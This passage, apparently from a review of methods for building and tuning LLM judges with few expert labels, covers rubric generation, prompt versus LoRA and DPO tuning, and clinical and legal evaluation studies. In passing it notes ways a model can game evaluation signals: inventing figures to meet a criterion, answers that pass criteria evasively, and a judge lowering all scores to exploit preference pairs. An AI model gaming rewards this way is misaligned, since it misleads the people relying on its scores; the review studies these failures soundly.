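The models mostly erred by giving too much credit. Lee and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash with the lawyers and found that it often did this because it treated similar legal concepts as the same. The lawyers were stricter than the model even though their instructions told them to be lenient and accept any legally equivalent argument. A rubric for such a judge should therefore list the concepts that are easily confused with the correct one and give no credit for them.

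Lee and colleagues also had judge models score the same answers from 0 to 10, with the full court judgment for reference. The models agreed with one another much better when they used the issue trees. But agreement between models is weak evidence of agreement with experts. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), merely sharing the structure of a rubric was enough to restore 62% of the agreement between judges. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording without human labels made judge models agree more with one another but not with people. (It also cites a method called CalibratedRubric, which drops criteria on which judges disagree, and which did bring them closer to human labels. Removing unclear criteria may be safer than letting a model reinterpret them.)

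Court records also have gaps. A judgment covers only the arguments that the parties made, so a model that finds a better argument gets no credit for it. Lee and colleagues also left out cases that depend on a judge's discretion, such as those about damages or shares of fault, and these are the cases where experts are hardest to replace.

### Letting a model write the rubric

If no such records exist, a model can draft the rubric and test it on sample answers. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, do this without any expert labels. The inputs are the task, some answers from a strong model, some from a weak model, and an expert's answer or reasoning if there is one. The central measure is what they call the strong–weak edge of a criterion:

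edge = pass rate of the strong model's answers − pass rate of the weak model's answers

If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers pass a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. An edge of zero means the criterion doesn't separate the two models, and a negative edge suggests it rewards the wrong thing.

Rubricon first writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then looks for missing criteria in four ways. It takes useful criteria from the other four drafts, and it checks that every explicit request in the task has a criterion. It also writes the worst answer it can that still passes the rubric, and a separate reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric lists the answer's faults. Finally, it writes an answer that meets every criterion, and the reviewer lists what is still missing. The faults and omissions become new criteria. Rubricon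 then deletes any criterion that has an edge below −0.10 or that an evasive answer could pass, and repeats the adding and deleting steps once.

The researchers compared Rubricon's rubrics with expert-written ones on four benchmarks. For each task, they used both rubrics to rank answers from eight other models, some newer than the one that wrote Rubricon's rubrics. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative method and 0.364 for Rubricon's first draft. Pooling all five drafts without refinement gave 0.402 but used about 103 criteria per task instead of 32.

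The refinement clearly helps, but 0.428 is still a modest correlation. In Shah and colleagues' later tests, the tau between two clinicians' rubrics was about 0.42, which would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.6 if the scores were normally distributed. By this very rough comparison, Rubricon's rubrics are probably further from an expert's than a second expert's would be, though the tasks differ too much to be sure.

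A plausible criterion can make a rubric worse. In one example, a user asks whether over-the-counter medicine is enough for a friend whose throat is swelling after eating peanuts. Rubricon added a criterion against stating with certainty that this is anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. An answer that plainly called it anaphylaxis lost points relative to a more hesitant answer that the physicians' rubric rated lower. Across the eight answers, this and three other added criteria reduced the correlation with the physicians' rubric from 0.613 to 0.420. It rose to 0.925 after the deletion step.

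The deletion step also removed a criterion against telling the user that the situation can safely be managed at home. Tkachenko and colleagues consider such criteria shallow because almost any answer passes them. Removing them makes sense for ranking good models, but a hospital would want to keep this one because the rare answer that fails it could kill someone. The edge measure also gives no reason to keep a criterion that catches a mistake made by both the strong and the weak model, because such a criterion has an edge of zero.

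Two of the failed experiments by Tkachenko and colleagues are useful to anyone with few experts. Showing the model expert-written rubrics for other tasks did not improve the rubrics it drafted, perhaps because tasks differ too much. Comparing answers with a single expert's answer produced criteria that penalized valid alternatives. The team recommends that experts always review the finished rubric. They expect this to take much less time than writing one from scratch, but they did not measure the saving.

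OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, starts with a rubric written by people and has a model add to it. The method takes two answers to the same question, one from a model in training and one from an earlier version of it. Another model lists differences between the answers that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria. Eight such comparisons add about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed. Comparing two answers is easier for a model than judging one alone, and each new criterion has to come from something in the answers, which makes the model less likely to invent requirements.

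The method was tested by using rubrics as rewards to train models, then scoring those models on new science questions with expert-written rubrics. The starting model scored 33.6 before this training.

| Rubric used in training | Score on expert rubrics |
|---|---|
| None (a judge's overall score) | 36.7 |
| Written by a model | 37.1 |
| Written by experts | 39.2 |
| Written by experts, plus criteria from single answers | 40.9 |
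| Written by experts, plus criteria from pairs of answers | 41.5 |

Expert-written rubrics led to higher scores than model-written ones, and adding model-written criteria to the expert rubrics raised scores further. Most of that further gain also appeared when the model worked from single answers, so using pairs of answers added little here. These scores measure the quality of the trained model, which is only indirect evidence that the new criteria match what experts want.

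The limewater question shows why an expert should check the added criteria. Rezaei and colleagues give the statement that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as an example of a desirable detail missing from the original rubric. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A model comparing the two answers could easily have added that criterion, and a chemist would probably have removed it.

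### Applying the criteria also takes expertise

Non-experts can disagree with experts even when both use the same rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues tested this on ProfBench, a benchmark of professional tasks with expert-written criteria and expert verdicts on whether answers meet them. People who were not experts in the field regraded 367 of these criteria and agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time (kappa 0.281). GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts 72.5% of the time on the same criteria (kappa 0.455).

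The rubrics therefore did not contain all of the experts' knowledge. For example, a criterion may require an answer to identify the main risk of a bond, and a lay grader may not recognise the risk when the answer describes it in other words. The model probably did better than the lay graders because it has more knowledge of finance and physics. If a team can't afford experts to check its judge's grading, lay graders with a rubric may not be an adequate substitute, since this evidence suggests that the judge may grade better than they do.

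The comparison is limited because the researchers did the regrading themselves, and other non-experts might do better or worse. The 367 criteria also seem harder than average, since GPT-5 mini reached a kappa of 0.581 on the full set of more than 3,400. Without a second expert's verdicts on the same criteria, it is unclear how far 0.455 is from the best achievable score.

Rezaei and colleagues similarly found that judge models matched human grading of individual criteria less closely on expert-level science than on everyday questions. The average AUC across several models was 0.768 for the science questions and 0.811 for the everyday ones.

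### What makes a criterion gradable?

Tkachenko et al. and Rezaei et al. broadly agree that a criterion should test one thing, have a clear condition for passing, and make sense without any other document. The last point is essential if the judge sees only the answer and the criterion, as in Rubricon.

Limiting each criterion to one fact avoids disputes about partial credit. If a criterion asks for the right dose and a warning about liver damage, graders will disagree about an answer that has only the dose. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judge models were stricter than experts about whether answers met the criteria, probably because the two groups treated partly met criteria differently. If a criterion can't be split, it should specify whether a partial answer passes.

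The condition should be something that a grader can point to in the text. The same paper compared judges with experts on pairs of answers, where guessing would give 50% agreement. The two groups agreed 78% to 84% of the time on which answer better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which was more clearly executed.

A judge model may misapply a criterion that is worded conditionally. One of Rubricon's criteria required that if an answer mentioned whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, is an essential medicine, it correctly say that it is. The judge failed an answer that never mentioned this status. A criterion should also not require details that the answering model cannot know, such as a figure from a report it hasn't seen, because a model that invents the figure would then score higher than one that admits it doesn't have it.

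Weights show the judge's users which criteria matter most. Rubricon gives critical criteria 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. But under a weighted sum, an answer with a dangerous error can still score well by meeting less important criteria. If the weights add up to 20, an answer that recommends a fatal dose but meets every other criterion loses only 5 points and scores 75%. The rubric needs a rule that an answer with an error like this fails outright.

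The table applies this advice to the vague criterion about clinical facts, for the 50 kg user who asks about acetaminophen. The new wording and weights are invented.

| Version | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | Includes all relevant clinical facts | Not stated |
| Rewritten | Gives a maximum daily dose of acetaminophen no higher than X mg | 5, and the answer fails outright if it recommends more |
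| Rewritten | Warns that acetaminophen in cold and flu remedies counts towards the daily maximum | 3 |

A model could have drafted both new criteria, but a pharmacist should supply X after checking the user's age, liver function and other medicines.

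## What does tuning on a few hundred expert labels buy?

A rubric lists what a judge should look for, and expert labels show how strictly to apply it. Developers can use the labels to revise the judge's instructions, to add worked examples to the prompt, or to train the judge with supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization. Each method costs more than the one before it but doesn't always improve agreement with experts. In the studies so far, training has helped weak and middling models most, and the best general models, without this training, have sometimes matched or beaten the trained ones.

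### From instructions to preference pairs

The simplest method is to rewrite the judge's instructions. Developers compare its verdicts with the experts', look for patterns in the disagreements and add rules to correct them. The model's weights stay the same, and a few dozen labels can be enough to reveal a consistent fault. However, developers may pick a prompt that happens to suit those labels. Suppose they test 20 prompts on the same 40 outputs, and each prompt would agree with experts 80% of the time in the long run. If the prompts made their errors independently, the best would appear to agree about 91% of the time. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the real overestimate is smaller, but developers can measure it only with labels they didn't use to choose the prompt.

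The prompt also includes worked examples, typically one to five outputs with the experts' scores and ideally their reasons. With so few examples, the judge may copy something incidental, such as the scores that happen to appear in them. Examples also take a lot of computation when the documents are long, because the judge has to process them again for every new output.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself. Each training example consists of a prompt and the expert's scores, and training makes the model more likely to write those scores. Changing every weight takes a lot of memory and makes a small dataset easy to memorize, so developers usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a correction, called an adapter, made from two thin matrices:

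W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

The rank, r, is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. Training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 together hold about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. Training so few weights limits memorization but doesn't rule it out. A judge trained mostly on good outputs can also learn to give everything the most common score.

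Direct preference optimization (DPO) usually follows supervised fine-tuning. It needs two judgments of the same output, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training tries to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the prompt, including the output under review, y⁺ is the preferred judgment and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to judgment y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this stage. The logistic function, σ, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy, because smaller changes are then enough to make the loss small.

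The two models are identical when training starts, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred judgment and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.41. But the model can exploit any consistent difference between preferred and rejected judgments. If the rejected judgments always contain higher scores, the model can reduce the loss by scoring everything lower, without becoming more accurate at evaluating the outputs.

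### How far does better wording go?

Clearer instructions sometimes reduce a judge's error considerably. Genovese and colleagues describe a GPT-4o judge that scored answers to medical questions from 0 to 3. Its average error fell from 1.20 to 0.94 when the developers added expert-labelled examples, and to 0.62 when they added written guidelines. The comparison relied on a single reviewer, so the guidelines may partly reflect that person's preferences.

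Outside medicine, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) gave small judge models the full guidelines written for human annotators instead of a short rubric (*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*). On toxicity in shopping chatbots, this raised one model's Krippendorff's alpha from −0.40 to 0.76. Another model had been applying the scale partly in reverse, which is easy to correct. On bias and personalization, the longer guidelines helped some models and harmed others.

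More detail didn't help in a Russian radiology study. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) adjusted only the prompts and rating scales of six judge models and, despite the title, trained no weights. The models judged 180 model-written summaries of the records of 30 patients who had had abdominal CT scans. Eighteen radiologists worked in groups of three to agree on the scores for each summary.

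Describing only the top and bottom of the scale gave the best or joint-best overall agreement for all six judges. Describing every point was never best and tended to make the judges harsher, perhaps because they marked a summary down for any detail they couldn't find. No scale length was consistently best, but the judges contradicted themselves more often on the longer scales. One judge rated a summary's completeness 6 out of 7 and then 4 out of 10, naming the same faults both times.

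These differences are small, and the agreement is weaker than it looks. Borisov and colleagues used Kendall's W, which for two sets of ranks equals (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the Spearman correlation. A judge whose ranking was unrelated to the radiologists' would score about 0.5. The best overall value, 0.66, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.32, and the best value for any single criterion, 0.76 for relevance, corresponds to 0.52.

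Borisov and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with T-Pro 2.0, a version with extra training on Russian text. On the ten-point scale, the original agreed with the radiologists better on four of the five criteria, contrary to the paper's claim that T-Pro 2.0 did better on every criterion and scale. Training in the local language may still help, but this study doesn't show it.

### Every method on the same labels

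*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and DPO on one dataset. Seven physicians provided the labels by scoring AI-written summaries of patients' earlier visits with the PDSQI-9. Its nine items cover accuracy, citations, thoroughness, usefulness, organization, comprehensibility, succinctness, synthesis and stigmatizing language, mostly on a five-point scale. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a panel of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised the items over three rounds. The seven physicians then practised on shared examples until they agreed well enough to score alone.

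Croxford and colleagues used 160 summaries for development and 40 for testing. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) between each judge and the physicians on the test set.

| Judge | Rubric only | With examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.803 | 0.818 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.740 | 0.746 |
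| DeepSeek Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.721 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.332 | 0.004 | 0.356 | 0.560 |

All of these models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how good a judge can be now.

Examples helped o3-mini slightly but lowered the ICC of the other three models tested with them, and the smallest became useless. Training improved Llama substantially, but it still did much worse than the distilled Qwen model, which was not trained on these labels and can also run on a hospital's own computers. A team with a weak local judge should therefore try a better local model before training the one it has. Genovese and colleagues list instruction tuning among the most reliable approaches in this study, but no trained model came close to untrained o3-mini.

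Mixtral barely improved, although one fine-tuning run took 24 hours and one DPO run took 60, on two data-centre GPUs. The training may have been too weak to change the model much. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a thousandth of the rate used to fine-tune Llama, and memory limits restricted the other settings. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models have nothing to learn from such labels.

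To make the judges less lenient, Croxford and colleagues trained them with DPO on preference pairs, with the physicians' median scores as the preferred judgment and the same scores plus one point as the rejected judgment. Mixtral's typical score stayed one point above the physicians' after training. Llama was typically two points too harsh after fine-tuning and matched the physicians' scores at the median after DPO, so its scores rose, although the pairs were meant to lower them. The two Llama versions also used adapters of different ranks, which may explain part of the improvement.

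### What does the 0.818 compare?

The figure for o3-mini compares the median of the seven physicians' scores with the median of seven judge runs. Not every physician scored every summary, so some medians may come from fewer than seven people. Taking the median removes much of the random variation on both sides. A hospital that runs the judge only once per summary doesn't reduce the judge's variation this way, so it will probably see lower agreement.

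The type of ICC also raises the reported value of 0.818. Croxford and colleagues used a version that measures the reliability of the average of two "raters", here the physicians' median and the judge's median. Reversing the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.818 / (2 − 0.818), or about 0.69, for the agreement between the two medians, which is close to the Krippendorff's alpha of 0.677 for the same comparison.

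This version of the ICC is also not affected by a constant offset, and o3-mini's scores were usually equal to the physicians' or one point higher. For Mixtral, which was more lenient, alpha was only 0.43 before training and 0.46 after, while the ICCs were about 0.74.

The choice of summaries probably made agreement easier too. Half of the 200 came from models the researchers had instructed only to make mistakes, such as inventing facts or leaving them out. A mixture of good and sabotaged summaries is easier to rank than a set from one well-made system. The confidence interval around 0.818 (0.772 to 0.854) is about as narrow as 320 independent scores would give, but the test set had only 40 summaries, so the true uncertainty is larger.

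In a more direct test, Croxford and colleagues replaced a physician on the panel with the judge and found no significant change in the panel's reliability. This is encouraging, but a test on 40 summaries could easily miss a modest difference.

They also tested a multi-agent version, in which one copy of o3-mini oversaw a discussion between a strict scorer and a lenient one. It reached 0.768. This version scored worse than a single judge, but it had only one run and no examples, while the single judge had seven runs. The discussions sometimes hid a fault. Both scorers gave one summary a 5 for organization because they judged it to be in chronological order. A single o3-mini found an event in the wrong place and gave the summary a 3, as the physicians had.

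In a second task, the judge scored 31 lists of patients' diagnoses drawn from another hospital's notes and could consult a reference list from experts. Without further tuning, o3-mini reached an ICC of 0.710. Mixtral's earlier training also seemed to help, since its ICC was 0.596 untrained, 0.641 after fine-tuning and 0.666 after DPO. That gain is larger than the one on the original task, but the confidence intervals overlap and it could be due to chance.

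One review by o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician paid $300 an hour took about 10 minutes, which cost about $50. Even the seven runs used for the headline result would cost only about 35 cents.

### Better results from training in 2026

Training worked better for Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026). They trained PrecepTron, a judge built on Qwen3-32B, with a separate LoRA adapter for each rubric. The table shows the share of scores close to the physicians' (within one point on a scale from 0 to 5, or within 10% of the maximum on other scales), with weighted kappa in brackets.

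| What the judge scored | Before training | After training | Between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses of difficult published cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Treatment decisions | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Emergency diagnoses | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |

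Training used only 2 to 46 patient cases per task, but each case had many answers. The diagnostic reasoning adapter learned from 93 scored answers to two cases. The treatment decision adapter also learned from two cases, which probably had around 1,000 scored answers, judging from the dataset's totals. The diagnostic adapter was tested on only four new cases and the treatment adapter on three, so the results are weak evidence of how the judge would handle a wider range of patients.

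Prompting with the same labels was unreliable. Five worked examples lowered accuracy on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. GEPA, a program that rewrites a prompt and keeps the version that best matches the experts, lowered accuracy on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Buckley and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning over prompting when a judge falls short. That advice is sound for Qwen3-32B, but they did not try worked examples or GEPA on the leading models. With only the rubric, Claude Opus 4.6 still beat PrecepTron on treatment decisions (84%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on diagnostic reasoning (68%).

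The gains may not all reflect better judgment. When a judge gave no readable score, the researchers assigned it the score farthest from the physicians', so a model that learned only to answer in the right format would have improved.

Training helped Qwen3-32B much more than Mixtral, probably in part because its learning rate peaked at 2,000 times Mixtral's. Qwen3-32B is also a newer model, and each adapter was trained on only one rubric.

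PrecepTron also shows how a judge can overfit to common scores. Most answers in the dataset were good, so Buckley and colleagues repeated answers with the rarer low and middle scores up to five times during training. Without this repetition, kappa on consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51 (averaged over three training runs), while accuracy fell by only two points. Repetition made little difference on most other tasks. On emergency diagnoses, kappa fell after training even though accuracy rose.

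A judge that has already had a lot of training may gain less. In *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a further round of LoRA on 200 to 500 labelled examples per benchmark raised accuracy by 1.1 to 3.5 percentage points. The benchmarks were general, and a model wrote some of the wrong answers, so the labels were probably easier to learn from than specialists' ratings.

### Smaller corrections to a fixed model

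Some methods train far fewer numbers than LoRA. Janusko and colleagues trained 32 "virtual tokens", which are strings of numbers placed before the prompt that the model processes like words, though they don't match any real ones. Adding them to the short rubric improved agreement in all 12 combinations of model and criterion. But training used 9,615 labelled examples, so the study doesn't show that the method works with a few hundred.

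*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) left the judge's weights unchanged and trained a small correction to its internal calculations. Across 14 benchmarks, this raised the average Spearman correlation with human scores from 0.449 to 0.579. Fine-tuning matched the human ratings somewhat better but trained about 88 times as many parameters.

With very few labels, a regression on the judge's outputs may be the safer choice because it has only a handful of parameters to fit. It learns how the judge's scores relate to the experts'. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested several such regressions, and all of them consistently predicted human ratings better than the raw judge did. However, a regression that only shifts or stretches the scores can't correct their order. If a judge misses the danger in an answer and scores it the same as a safe one, the corrected scores will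 also be equal.

### When is training worth it?

Training is most useful when a hospital or law firm can't send its documents to an outside company and the best model it can run locally isn't good enough. In their review of 134 studies, Li and colleagues note that fine-tuned judges have somewhat lower agreement than the leading models, but cost less to run, give reproducible results and can run on site. PrecepTron needs a single GPU with 80 GB of memory.

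Lower running costs alone rarely justify paying for expert labels. At $50 per summary, one physician's scores for 160 training summaries would cost $8,000, enough for 160,000 o3-mini reviews at 5 cents each. The savings may justify tuning for a team that already has the labels or has an enormous number of documents to review.

In *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project*, Hudson, James and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train a Llama 4 model to recognise discharge summary entries that clinicians at Salford Royal Hospital in England had graded "perfect". The clinicians had already graded 1,876 summaries over four years, at about eight and a half minutes each. The summaries date from 2017 to 2021, so clinicians rather than language models wrote them. On test data, the model's F1 was 95% for instructions to the family doctor and 93% for advice to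 patients. It then processed 107,000 summaries in about 14 minutes.

The hospital had been grading about 47 summaries a month. If 70% of entries are perfect, the standard error of a monthly figure from 47 summaries is about 7 percentage points, which is enough to hide a real improvement or suggest a false one. With 1,000 summaries, it is about 1.4 points. The larger sample removed an apparent dip at the end of 2019, but increasing the sample size doesn't correct errors that the judge makes consistently.

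The F1 of 87% for changes to medication is harder to trust. The published error rates imply that about half of the test entries were perfect, but 90% of entries in the whole dataset were. The hospital would need to resolve this discrepancy before using the judge to monitor prescribing.

Before training, a team should check whether a better model or a clearer prompt is enough. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 scored responses from a handful of cases, including poor ones, with at least two physicians scoring each. They keep 80% of the cases for testing. If the judge still falls short, the team can use the remaining 20% for fine-tuning.

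The rubric should be stable before a team tunes a judge. A team can change a prompt in minutes, but a trained judge may keep applying the old standard until experts label new examples. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on, so moving to a better model means training again. The old labels remain usable if the standard hasn't changed.

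## Can a judge be trained without labelling every example by hand?

Experts can define the kinds of error that matter and how serious each one is, and a language model can then write the training examples. If a developer asks a model to put a dangerous error into a hospital letter, the request serves as a rough label for that letter. This method, called synthetic error injection, lets experts label the test set instead of every training example.

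The rough label may be wrong, because the model may add a harmless error or none at all. Developers therefore need a way to discard mislabelled examples without asking an expert to check each one.

### How MedVAL makes its training examples

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) presents MedVAL, a method for training judges to check a medical text against its source, such as a summary against the radiology findings it is based on. Physicians helped define four levels of risk, each with a number for how much the text is damaged.

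| Level | Damage | Effect of the errors | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no risk | 0 | None that matters clinically | Nothing |
| 2, low risk | 0.33 | Unlikely to influence decisions | Reviews the text if they wish |
| 3, moderate risk | 0.67 | Could plausibly affect decisions | Must review the text |
| 4, high risk | 1 | Could lead to unsafe decisions | Must rewrite the text |

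They also named ten types of error in three groups: hallucinations, omissions, and claims that are too strong or too weak. Training then has three stages:

1. A generator model takes a source and writes two texts. One is clean (or comes from a human writer, if the dataset has such a text). For the other, the generator receives an instruction to add errors at a randomly chosen level.
2. A validator model compares each text with the source, lists the errors and grades the damage. A consistency filter drops the pair if the grades are too far from what the generator was supposed to do.
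3. The developers fine-tune a judge on the remaining texts, using the validator's grades as labels.

GPT-4o was both generator and validator in the main experiments. The filter uses this consistency score:

score = 1 − [c² + (d − δ)² + (d − c − δ)²] / 6

Here δ is the intended damage, c is the grade of the clean text and d is the grade of the damaged text. The first two terms penalise a wrong grade for either text, and the third penalises a wrong gap between the two grades. The largest possible total is 6, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Aali and colleagues kept a pair if it scored at least 0.9.

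Suppose the generator's intended damage is 0.67, and the validator grades the clean text 0 and the damaged text 0.33. The score is 1 − (0 + 0.116 + 0.116) / 6, or about 0.96, so the pair is kept. If the intended damage were 1 and the grades were the same, the score would be about 0.85 and the pair would be discarded. The table gives three more cases.

| Intended damage | Grade of clean text | Grade of damaged text | Score | Kept? |
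|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | No |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | No |

In the first row, the generator was asked for moderate risk, but the damaged text enters the training set as low risk. The score is the same whether the generator did less damage than requested, which would make the label right, or the validator underrated the damage, which would make it wrong.

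Generators often fail to produce the risk level they are instructed to. The researchers used the same four instructions, in roughly equal numbers, to produce the test outputs, so about 25% should have been no risk, but physicians graded 36.7% that way. The validator's grades are therefore better labels than the instructions.

But the filter offers little protection against a validator that misses errors. If a validator graded every text 0, all the pairs with an intended damage of 0 or 0.33 would still pass. About half the training set would remain, all of it labelled "no risk". In practice, 1,131 of 2,000 pairs (57%) passed.

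Errors that fall within GPT-4o's knowledge gaps can also get through the filter. GPT-4o can deliberately plant only errors it can identify, so it will probably recognise them again as validator. Other errors can appear only by accident, perhaps in a text meant to be clean. The validator then grades that text 0, the filter passes it, and the new judge is trained to treat it as safe. This is the problem of shared ignorance again, except that training now copies the gap into another model.

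### How well did the trained judges match physicians?

Aali and colleagues used physicians' labels only for testing. Twelve physicians graded 840 outputs from six tasks without knowing which contained planted errors. The table shows each judge's F1 before and after training, first for choosing among the four levels and then for separating safe outputs (levels 1 and 2) from unsafe ones (levels 3 and 4).

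| Judge | Four levels, before | Four levels, after | Safe or unsafe, before | Safe or unsafe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 12.8% | 42.9% | 15.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 25.9% | 46.5% | 68.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 52.7% | 80.0% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 47.4% | 54.0% | 80.9% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 58.7% | 85.8% | 84.9% |
| Average | 36.7% | 51.0% | 66.2% | 82.8% |

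The most useful result is for Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. After training without expert labels, it did better on the four levels than untrained models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Average safe-or-unsafe F1 rose from 66% to 83%, but most of that rise comes from Llama 3.2-3B, which was almost useless beforehand. Without that model, the average rises from 79% to 83%. GPT-4o's safe-or-unsafe F1 did not improve, and its gain on the four levels was not statistically significant.

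The paper's published recall figures for unsafe and safe outputs are also probably swapped. For untrained Llama 3.2-3B, the paper reports a recall of 8.6% on unsafe outputs and 96.0% on safe ones, with an accuracy of 47.4%. But physicians graded 44.4% of the outputs unsafe, so those recalls would give an accuracy of 57%. Swapping the two columns makes the figures consistent for all five models.

The swap would change what the results mean for safety. As labelled, training made GPT-4o worse at catching unsafe outputs, with recall falling from 83.5% to 79.2%. With the columns swapped, recall would have risen from 86.1% to 90.6%, with more false alarms. The F1 scores in the table would then measure how well the judges recognise safe outputs. For unsafe outputs, average F1 would rise from about 71% to 77%, less than the headline improvement.

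Results also varied by task. The next table gives Krippendorff's alpha between physicians and the four-level F1 of two judges.

| Task | Used in training? | Alpha between physicians | Qwen3-4B, before and after | GPT-4o, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensing a patient's message into a question | Yes | 0.560 | 0.299, 0.374 | 0.360, 0.361 |
| Turning a consultation into a note | No | 0.830 | 0.552, 0.490 | 0.618, 0.673 |
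| Summarising radiology findings | Yes | 0.861 | 0.530, 0.562 | 0.519, 0.564 |
| Putting a radiologist's conclusions into plain language | No | 0.872 | 0.390, 0.537 | 0.587, 0.605 |
| Answering a question about medication | Yes | 0.904 | 0.357, 0.557 | 0.598, 0.695 |
| Translating a hospital record into Spanish | No | 0.943 | 0.364, 0.424 | 0.439, 0.483 |

Aali and colleagues report that judges do better where physicians agree more, with a correlation of 0.67 for GPT-4o. With only six tasks, that correlation could easily be due to chance, and the alphas come from just 15 outputs per task. Translation doesn't fit the pattern, because physicians agreed on it most but GPT-4o had its second-lowest score there. That low score is probably due to the judge rather than to disagreement among physicians.

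The claim that MedVAL approaches expert level is based on a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the judge is worse than an expert by more than a set margin. The researchers took the 90 outputs that several physicians had graded and used the majority grade as the reference. They compared GPT-4o's F1 with that of one physician chosen at random for each output. GPT-4o passed the test at a margin of 0.05.

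In one respect this was a hard test, because the physician's own grade had helped decide the majority. That also makes the result surprising, since physicians who agree at an alpha of 0.848 should match their own majority very well, while GPT-4o's four-level F1 on the full test set was only 0.587. Two of the tasks also had only two physicians, who can't form a majority when they disagree, so the results on all 840 outputs deserve more weight.

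### What did the filter add?

Much of the benefit came from having GPT-4o as a teacher. Training Qwen3-4B on all of GPT-4o's examples, without filtering, raised its four-level F1 from 42.8% to 51.1%. Filtering added another 1.6 points. It helped the weakest model more, raising Llama 3.2-3B's F1 from 33.4% to 42.9%.

Without a stronger teacher, the gains were mostly small. Qwen3-4B reached only 43.3% when it generated, graded and filtered its own examples. Llama 3.2-3B improved from 12.8% to 22.1% this way, although only 3% of its examples passed the filter. A hospital that can't use an outside model even for invented or public examples can therefore expect much less from the method.

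### Are planted errors like real ones?

The test outputs were generated with the same kind of instructions as the training texts, so a judge could do well partly by learning what planted errors look like. Aali and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the judges also improved on tasks outside the training set. This is only partly reassuring, because those outputs contained planted errors too, and one of the tasks, putting a radiologist's conclusions into plain language, closely resembled a training task. On MEDEC, a separate benchmark of errors in clinical notes, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.0% to 63.3% and GPT-4o Mini's from 53.3% to 54.4%.

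Natural errors may differ in kind. The instructions called for "inconsistencies", which probably encourages a model to contradict the source rather than leave something out. Of the errors that physicians found, 45.7% were fabricated claims and only 14.0% were missing ones. DeLucia and colleagues found that judges are particularly bad at noticing dangerous omissions, so a test with few omissions may make them look better than they are.

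About a quarter of the test outputs, roughly 210, were generated under an instruction to avoid clinically meaningful errors, so any errors in them were natural. Reporting results for these outputs separately could help show how much performance drops without planted errors.

Unsafe outputs are also likely to be much rarer in practice than the 44% in this test. If only 5% of a hospital's outputs were unsafe, about 70% to 80% of the trained GPT-4o's alarms would be false at its published rates, depending on which way round the columns should be. Before relying on a judge like this, a hospital needs physicians to label some of its own unaltered outputs.

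### Agreement among several judges

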